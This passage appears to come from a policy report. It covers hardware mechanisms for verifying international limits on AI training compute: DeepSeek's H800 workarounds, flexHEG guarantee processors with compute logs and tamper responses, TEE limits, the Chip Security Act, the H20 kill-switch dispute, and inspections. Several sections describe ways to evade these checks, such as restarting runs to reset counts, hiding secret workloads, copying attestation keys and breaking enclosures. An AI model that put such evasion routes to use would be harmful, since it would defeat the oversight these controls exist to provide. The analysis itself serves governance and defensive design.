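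It is hard to say how much the slower links hindered DeepSeek, since it did not train the same model on H100s. Some of the measures would have been useful on H100s too. The links that Nvidia had slowed still carried about 160 GB per second for each chip in one direction, more than three times the 50 GB per second of the network between the servers. The network was therefore the tighter bottleneck for sending tokens to experts, and the American rule had not slowed it.

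A shortage of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than slow links did. Zhao and colleagues say their network design could in theory have connected 16,384 accelerators, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

### Why a stricter limit would be harder to plan around

DeepSeek's success doesn't mean that engineers could plan around any limit on communication. Suppose that one training step needs a time *C* for calculations and *M* for communication. If the chips do one after the other, the step takes *C* + *M*. If they do both at once, it takes at least the longer of the two:

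max(*C*, *M*).

When communication time *M* equals calculation time *C*, as it roughly did for DeepSeek, communicating and calculating at the same time can halve the length of a step. If communication takes 100 times as long as calculation, the overlap shortens the step only from 101*C* to 100*C*.

The fixed-set proposal would put training in this second situation. The version described earlier would allow less than 1 GB per second between a group of chips and the outside. Each of DeepSeek's servers had eight network cards that carried 50 GB per second each, or 400 GB per second together. If every server were its own fixed set, its outside connection would be at least 400 times slower. Training could slow down by much less than that, because larger groups could keep more of the traffic inside and methods that exchange updates less often would reduce the rest. But DeepSeek's techniques alone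 would not overcome such a limit.

The H800's limit was also roughly the reverse of a fixed set, because it slowed the links inside each server and left the network between servers alone. The DeepSeek run is therefore good evidence that a mild limit on link speed won't prevent large-scale training, but it provides little evidence on whether a fixed set would.

### Chips that were already in China

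The 2023 rule stopped new sales without a licence, but it couldn't slow down or recall the chips that Nvidia had already delivered. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* appeared more than a year after the rule changed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek using H800s to run its V3 and R1 models for users, at an average of 1,850 tokens per second per chip. The paper also discusses preparing these models for Huawei's own AI hardware, which an American limit would not affect.

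Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also led to a dispute. The US government has continued to change its policy, most recently in January with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

An agreement might also need to tighten a limit after the chips are in use, for example if new training methods need less communication. That would require an adjustable cap, like the one O'Gara and colleagues describe, rather than a fixed link speed like the H800's.

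## A sealed enclosure with its own rule-checking processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put a small trusted computer, called a guarantee processor, beside each accelerator. The processor would monitor data going in and out and could stop work that breaks a rule. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor and accelerator from tampering. Licences and fixed sets each enforce one kind of rule, but the guarantee processor would run ordinary software, so the parties to an agreement could give it new rules without replacing any hardware.

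The concept comes from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set two main requirements. Even highly sophisticated tampering should not be able to bypass the checks without permanently ruining the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo suggested that such a device could make even human inspections unnecessary, and it set the end of 2025 as the target for convincing prototypes.

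The claims in later papers were more cautious. In the interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) were confident that some version would work but unsure how secure it could be at a reasonable cost. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) widened the definition and made destroying the accelerator optional. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compared ways to build the mechanism.

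### A training run under a cap

Suppose that an agreement caps training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a company starts a run on 2,048 accelerators. In the design Petrie and Aarne favour, everything that enters or leaves an accelerator passes through an interlock, a gate that the guarantee processor controls. The run would go like this:

1. The operator switches the accelerators off for long enough to clear their memory. When they restart, each guarantee processor picks a new session ID and sets its count of operations to zero.
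2. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys in a local table or asks an outside authority to approve the group.
3. Each guarantee processor creates a random key, sends it only to the approved partners, and uses it to encrypt everything its accelerator sends.
4. As the accelerators work, each guarantee processor logs the number of operations and sends the log along with the results.
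5. If combining results would take the total over the cap, the guarantee processor refuses to allow it.

The encryption works like a fixed set, except that the members can change from one run to the next. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power.

The log has a separate figure for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data. When a guarantee processor receives a log, it adds any accelerators missing from its own and keeps the higher figure for the rest. A single running total would count some work twice. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and B adds 1,000 before returning the result, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate figures give the right answer:

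| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends the result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

At 28 bytes per accelerator, the log for this run would be about 57 KB. For a million accelerators it would be 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. But accelerators also send many small messages, so a real system would probably have to send only the changes to the log.

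A company could hide earlier work from the log by presenting the results of one run as "training data" for the next, whose compute count would start again from zero. The proposed remedy is to hash all incoming data and accept it only if an auditor has checked its origin or its hash has been on record for some months. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per run and a three-month wait, a company would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months, to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months. Small amounts of data, such as users' prompts, could enter immediately, but the guarantee processor would record the running total.

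Reaching the cap doesn't damage the accelerator. The guarantee processor blocks the forbidden step and could also cut the accelerator's communications or reduce its power. The company keeps the model it has trained so far and can get a signed certificate that the run stayed below the cap. The certificate needn't reveal the exact number of operations or anything about how the model works.

This kind of cap doesn't require the guarantee processor to distinguish training from inference. Racks used only for inference don't combine their results, so each would take months to reach the cap. A restart would clear a rack's own count, but the reloaded model weights would still carry the count from their training. The agreement would therefore have to exempt approved models that exceeded the cap before the agreement took effect.

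### Knowing what the accelerator calculated

The total is only as reliable as each guarantee processor's information about its own accelerator. The processor could read the accelerator's performance counters, examine the instructions sent to the accelerator, or estimate the work from the accelerator's power consumption. Counters are the easiest to use, but the verifier may not trust the chip that reports them. Power readings are harder to falsify without altering the hardware, but less precise.

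Enforcing more complicated rules, such as a ban on reinforcement learning, requires knowing what the operations were for. Software could look for typical patterns, but as with Nvidia's limit on mining, a developer willing to break the rules openly could keep changing a forbidden job until the software accepted it. This would be riskier for a developer who feared discovery, because the verifier could re-examine old logs with better software.

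Petrie and Aarne think the most promising method is for developers to declare each operation as the accelerator performs it. The guarantee processor then recalculates a random part of the results to check the declarations. It would need about half a percent of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator would produce 10 KB of declarations per second, so 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB per second. No single guarantee processor could store all of this, so the processors would have to share the analysis. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to develop the language for the declarations and the system for checking them.

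### Sensors, keys and self-destruction

The enclosure must detect attempts to get in. One method runs a fine conductor back and forth through the walls and measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts it. Another measures how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, although the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only against metal probes. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage changes and rapid heating or cooling. A battery keeps the sensors running when the main power is off. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues also want the loss of battery power to trigger the tamper response.

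The tamper response can do several things, depending on what the agreement needs.

| Protection | What it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seals that show damage | Tampering that inspectors would not notice | The accelerator works until inspectors arrive |
| Erasing secret keys | False certificates and the theft of encrypted data | The accelerator may still work without its guarantee processor |
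| Disabling the accelerator | Any later use of the chip | Attacks that the sensors miss |

The verifier recognises a genuine device by its signature, and a device that has erased its private key can't sign any more certificates. A physically unclonable function can erase the key without a battery. It calculates the key from tiny irregularities in the hardware, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall, so breaking the wall destroys the key. However, the calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Active sensors can respond in about a millisecond.

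There are several ways to disable the accelerator itself. Capacitors could damage it with a surge of voltage, and engineers could add them to existing designs. Another option is antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. Closing thousands or millions of them could stop the chip from working, but the manufacturer would have to design them into it. A more experimental idea is to burn the chip with nanothermite, which releases intense heat.

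Seals may be enough against a state that wants to cheat without being caught, since inspectors could find the damage later. They won't stop a state that has decided to leave the agreement openly, so a guarantee about future use needs a device that disables the accelerator. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

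### False alarms and repairs

A false alarm in a self-destructing device destroys an accelerator, whereas one in a seal only leads to an inspection. If each of a data centre's 100,000 accelerators had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, the owner would lose about 100 a year, worth roughly $3 million at the 2025 price of an H100. That might be acceptable, but a fault that set off thousands of devices together would not be. The interim report therefore calls for thorough testing for false alarms and for sensors that an attacker can't trigger on a large scale.

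Ordinary breakdowns are a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 had been unexpected, about 360 would have been hardware problems, or 0.15 per accelerator per year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have up to 11 a year, although some might need only a restart.

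If each enclosure holds one accelerator, technicians could replace the whole unit when it fails. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, but anyone who opens it for repairs could tamper with the contents. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after a few failures. Spares suit racks whose accelerators all connect through central switches better than Google's grid layout, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

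The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for each Nvidia B200. A thin, heat-conducting wall could fit between the chip and its cooler. Alternatively, the enclosure could contain its own coolant loop that passes heat to a second loop outside, so no liquid has to cross the wall.

### Where to put the guarantee processor

A guarantee processor could be a new chip or an existing server component adapted for the role. The comparison below follows Petrie and Aarne's analysis.

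| Location | Security | Likely delay | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own security processor | Access to everything on the chip and hard to tamper with, but a secret design that outsiders can't easily check | Short if a firmware update is enough | No new hardware, but substantial help from the chip's maker |
| Network card | Direct view of traffic between servers, with a simpler design than a main processor | Possible to add to existing machines | Operators may have to replace their own network security systems |
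| Modified HBM | Direct access to weights and other working data | New memory chips and new accelerators | Changes to a critical part, but one design could suit several accelerators |
| Separate processor in an expansion slot | Easiest to inspect, but away from the main data path and easier to feed false readings | Possible to add to existing machines | Least disruption to the accelerator |

Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card for a project that doesn't depend on the accelerator's maker. But the card doesn't carry the traffic on the faster links inside a rack, so an enclosure around each accelerator would leave those links uncontrolled. An enclosure around the whole rack would avoid this but make repairs harder. Putting the guarantee processor in the memory would let it monitor the accelerator's work better. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes a small open-source chip beneath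 the HBM that observes memory traffic directly and checks random samples of the calculations.

The timetable depends mostly on whether existing machines can use the design. If it is easy to add to them, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment to take two to four years. If manufacturers have to build it into new accelerators, redesigning all the leading models could take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, their new chips would have displaced the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies may still be using the data centres they are building now well after 2030.

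They estimate that development would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. They guess that AI companies might accept an extra cost for the finished hardware of 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent with high-level support.

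Early prototypes covered only part of the design. The interim report describes work on a proof of concept using ordinary components, at less than $5,000 per unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. A prototype that took detailed power measurements existed by April 2025. Petrie and Aarne still listed the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the log of operations and the automatic checks as future projects.

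### What existing secure processors can do

Many servers already have a weaker form of this protection, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It runs a program in an isolated area of an ordinary processor, encrypts the program's memory, and signs a report of which software the processor loaded. Companies use TEEs to assure customers that a cloud provider can't read their data. A verifier could use these reports to check that a server had loaded an approved program.

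The report covers only the program in the isolated area. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the same machine could run a second program that nobody monitors. If a data centre with 10,000 accelerators secretly used 1 percent of its capacity this way, it would reach MIRI's upper threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little under four months. Memory challenges or power measurements could help find the missing capacity.

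Researchers have also broken commercial TEEs through physical attacks. Gloria Z considers such security flaws numerous but fixable, partly because AI companies have a commercial reason to fix them. That is plausible for software bugs, but customers who want protection from a dishonest cloud provider may not pay for protection from a state.

The reports also depend on secret keys that the manufacturer puts in each chip. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid reports without the chip. Gloria Z counts this reliance on manufacturers among the hardest problems, with no settled solution.

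*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, favours the sealed enclosure and guarantee processor because purely mathematical proofs still take far too much computation for AI.

### Changing the rules

A guarantee processor installs new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. It checks each signature against a stored list and counts each signer once. If the agreement requires five signatures out of seven, for example, any five parties can change the rules, any three can block a change, and a forger would need to steal five keys.

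Different changes could require different numbers of signatures. A few parties might be able to adjust a number within an agreed range, while replacing all the software might require nearly all of them to sign. An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required for later updates, so the parties would have to protect that power especially well. In an agreement between only two states, each would probably insist on a veto, which would also let either one block an urgent security fix.

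An owner could avoid a new rule by not installing the firmware that contains it. To prevent this, the guarantee processor can require a new licence at regular intervals, each stating the oldest firmware version allowed. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform almost 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations under the old rules, nearly 800 times the draft treaty's upper threshold for a training run. A shorter interval would reduce this amount but make the owner more dependent on regular deliveries of licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing the licences in through a data diode, a connection that physically limits data to one direction.

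Owners may also worry that a majority will impose much harsher rules later. One answer is a permanent set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size, that any owner can always return to. But if someone found a security flaw in that version, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation, and owners could keep using the flawed version for as long as they liked.

### Looking for hidden functions

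Each side would want to know that the guarantee processor has no backdoor that would expose that side's work or let the other side cheat. This is easier to establish for a small separate chip than for a whole accelerator, because the designers can publish the small chip's plans without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Owners could compile the firmware from its public source code and review everything the device sends out.

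To check that the factory followed the published plans, inspectors would pick finished chips at random, scan their circuits and compare them with the plans. If 1 percent of the chips had an alteration that a scan could reveal, scanning 299 chips would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. An alteration in every chip would show up in the first scan, but only if the scan was detailed enough.

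Another approach is to run the same program on three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. A single dishonest manufacturer then couldn't change the outcome, although its processor might still disrupt the accelerator. The designers could also use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture. Their regular structure makes unexpected changes easier to see, and the parties can vary the configuration so that a hidden circuit no longer fits.

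A state that helps design the enclosure might leave a subtle weakness that these checks miss and only it knows how to use. If workers add the guarantee processor at a late stage, someone could also divert accelerators before they receive one. The interim report suggests pairing the processor and accelerator cryptographically so that the accelerator can't work alone, but this would require changing the accelerator.

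### Whether a seal can hold against a state

The main objection is that no sealed device is known to withstand a state that can study it for as long as it likes. Four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices, when Petrie and Aarne wrote their report. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, so they are hard to judge independently. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) made the general point that an attacker with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract its secrets.

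The designers have become more doubtful that an enclosure could withstand a state. The August 2024 interim report said it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could.

They reply that the device doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it costs more than cheating is worth. The cost depends on how many accelerators a cheater needs. Stealing a secret might require only one, but a large training run requires many. At the speed MIRI assumed for its draft treaty, about 32 H100s running for a year would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and about 3,200 would reach 10<sup>26</sup>. If one team could free an H100 from its enclosure every week and use it immediately, it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over a year, but 10<sup>26</sup> would take about 11 years. Making physical attacks difficult therefore protects much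 better against very large runs than against runs just above the treaty's threshold. This protection fails if the state finds a software flaw that works on every device.

Random inspections are more likely to catch widespread tampering than tampering with a few devices. Suppose a state has 100,000 sealed accelerators and opening one always leaves a visible mark. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a broken seal, inspectors would need to check about 93 accelerators if the state had opened 3,200, but about 9,000 if it had opened 32. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every device could also send a regular signal that it is intact, so inspectors could investigate any that went silent. This would catch attacks that interrupted the signal, even on a few devices, but not an attacker who extracted a device's key and used it to keep sending the signal.

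Petrie and Aarne also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that still made secret violations harder. The convention is a poor precedent, because it has no regular inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

Their recommended programme starts with seals that show tampering, cameras and maintenance rules, which they think could be ready in one to three years. They treat enclosures that can resist an openly hostile state as a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether such enclosures can work. The hope in the memo was to make inspectors unnecessary, but this version requires them from the start.

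## Legislation, suspicion of kill switches and consent between rival states

Rival states won't use an on-chip limit unless both accept it, however well it works. The United States has been debating built-in controls since 2025, mainly to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. China has accused Nvidia of hiding such controls in chips sold there. Both disputes are about trade, but an agreement on AI compute would face the same objections.

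### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with.

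The bill doesn't specify how to check a chip's location. One popular method, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, uses trusted servers in known places. A server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the speed-of-light limit puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also delay it. Like the attestation described earlier, the method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key.

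A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a model. The part of the original bill closest to an AI agreement was a one-year study of further mechanisms. It would have covered "workload verification" (checking what a chip is calculating) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The study would also have estimated the cost of defeating each method at scale.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed that July, loosened the bill by also accepting on-site audits and certificates from American companies that all their chips were accounted for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees,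 at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares his amendment with the original Senate bill.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted them |
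| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Do audits alone qualify? | No, each chip needs a mechanism | Yes, if Commerce accepts them |
| Topics named for further study | Tamper resistance, workload verification, altering illicit chips | Tamper resistance |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It may require it |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden American competitiveness, among other conditions |

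The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch" (which lets someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because the amendment does not change the department's other powers.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act. The Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Act in the final bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill,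 but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland expected the Act to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The final text had not yet come out, so it was unclear whether the clause on kill switches had survived.

### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese data centres to comply with American export rules. In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted restrictions on the chip, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company, PC Gamer reported. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and a remote shutdown function in Nvidia's chips. It demanded documents about this alleged backdoor, a hidden means of access, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

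Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied the accusation in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He also argued that such functions should not exist, because a switch that can disable many machines is a single point of failure that attackers could learn to use. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and supercomputers, so the damage could go far beyond AI.

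Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. He also objected on grounds of ownership, comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to optional software that customers install and control themselves.

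The regulator's suspicion was understandable, though it doesn't show that the H20 had either function. Less than three months earlier, a bill had been introduced in the US Senate that would require location checks and a study of how to alter illicitly acquired chips. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan had also called for exploring location verification. Nvidia could truthfully deny that its current chips had a kill switch, but it couldn't promise that a future American law would never require one. Its customers also couldn't confirm the denial without examining the chip and its firmware in detail.

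### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software for monitoring large numbers of accelerators. Installation was optional for customers, and the software could report on a chip but not change how the chip worked. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes how the software could estimate a chip's location from data about the chip and network delays. Nvidia says that by May 2026 the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available and used cryptographic checks to confirm that chips were genuine and unaltered.

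In November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software, which had been optional, if they wanted to become official partners and get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November it announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 accelerators and would let customers prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

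This was a big change for a company whose industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. It doesn't contradict Reber's denial, since the software cannot shut a chip down. But it fits less well with his idea of consent, because a customer who needs Nvidia's chips can hardly refuse the software. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners told Martin (2026) that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for their chips.

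### Who controls the limit

An export control can work on these terms because the seller's government sets the conditions and the buyer can accept or refuse them. In an agreement between rivals, the buyer's government is one of the parties. If Washington alone controlled a shutdown function in China's accelerators, China would be giving its rival a weapon as well as a means of verification. Washington could use the shutdown function in an unrelated dispute, and Beijing would have to plan for that even if it trusted the current American president.

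A location check reveals where a chip is but can't stop it from working. A remote kill switch lets whoever controls it, including a thief with the right key, disable every chip at once. An expiring licence is less abrupt, because the chips keep working until it runs out. But an owner might reasonably call it a slow kill switch, since a government can still shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its licences.

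Both states could share control by requiring a signature from each side on every licence. Neither could then permit forbidden work alone, and each could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. The threat of retaliation might discourage either side from doing this unfairly, but it would be uneven if one state had several times as much computing power, since that state would lose more in a mutual shutdown. A state that makes its own chips could also build some without the licence check, so inspectors would have to visit factories as well as data centres.

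Memory wipes and network taps put the controls outside the accelerator, so neither side has to accept a permanent switch inside its chips. They still need consent, and a prover would want to examine any wipe software the verifier supplied, because a program able to overwrite all of a server's memory could do a lot of damage. Unlike with a switch inside the chip, the prover can disconnect the equipment and leave the agreement, and its accelerators will be intact. That makes wipes easier to accept, but they can't restrain a state that has decided to leave.

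### Smuggling and the argument for chip features

Evidence of smuggling supports the case for location checks. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. If these were all H100s at the 2025 price, there would be about 32,000, which at MIRI's assumed speed could reach the draft treaty's upper threshold in about nine hours. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that smugglers usually buy chips legally through a company in a third country, relabel them and ship them on, after which the company disappears. An export office with few staff can't trace every such shipment. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that technical checks would make the existing controls more effective.

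A regular location check is probably the most useful chip feature for an agreement on AI. It would at least reveal that a chip had stopped responding, whereas a wipe cannot affect an accelerator that inspectors don't know about. The check would do nothing about chips already missing.

Reber's warning about single points of failure is a good reason not to build a remote kill switch. It is a weaker argument against location checks, as Nvidia's own read-only software shows. His objection to secret backdoors wouldn't apply to a limit whose design both governments had published and examined. But the limit could still be a single point of failure, because a flaw in it could affect every chip that has it.

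### The civil-liberties objection

Civil-liberties campaigners opposed the Clipper Chip because it would give the government a way into other people's equipment, and they feared that officials would find new uses for that access. The original Chip Security Act gives this fear some support. It would let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current user, and consider further mechanisms for "any national security or foreign policy objective" it thought appropriate, wording that could cover almost anything.

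The House amendment addresses part of this. It drops that open-ended purpose and exempts chips in the United States and chips not meant for AI data centres. When the department considers stronger mechanisms, it must prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. But the amendment keeps the record of locations and users. For a rival state, such a record could also serve as a list of targets, so an agreement would have to settle who may see it. Random on-site inspections of declared facilities would reveal less about the movement of individual chips.

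### Inspectors and whistleblowers instead

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need new technology. Under its proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, most of which the companies already log for their own use. With this access, they could enforce rules that no chip could easily check, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

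The obvious objection is that the inspectors would learn the other side's trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these secrets through spies and cyberattacks, so inspections would expose little more. That may be true of research ideas, which spread quickly when employees change jobs. It is less convincing for model weights and security systems, because regular access would make them easier for a rival to steal. The article cites as precedent the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. But those inspectors did not learn how to build the weapons they counted, whereas AI inspectors would read the research itself.

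Inspectors inside known companies could also miss a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for one by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. The comparison could show that chips were missing but not who had them, and the smuggling cases suggest that the trail often ends at a company that no longer exists. Human inspection and location checks would therefore work better together than alone.

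Whistleblowers can also provide information without any change to the chips. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay them 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected when their reports lead to successful enforcement, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also protect them from being fired and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill could work well against commercial smugglers, who need many helpers and make large profits. Someone who reported a secret state project would be acting against their own government, and an American law couldn't protect them from it.

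### Where international talks stand

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. The request could cover wipes or on-chip limits but doesn't mention either.

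On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits hardware, although the two countries could use the dialogue to discuss such limits.

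Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, involves no other government and sets no limits on chips.

American export policy has moved faster than the talks. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there. The defence bill is set to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has already stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it had permission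 to export there. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* puts the company's revenue from Chinese data centres at close to zero. If that continues, limits built into American accelerators would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. An agreement that relied on chip features would need Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei to build them in too, and American inspectors would have as much reason to suspect those chips as China had to suspect the H20.
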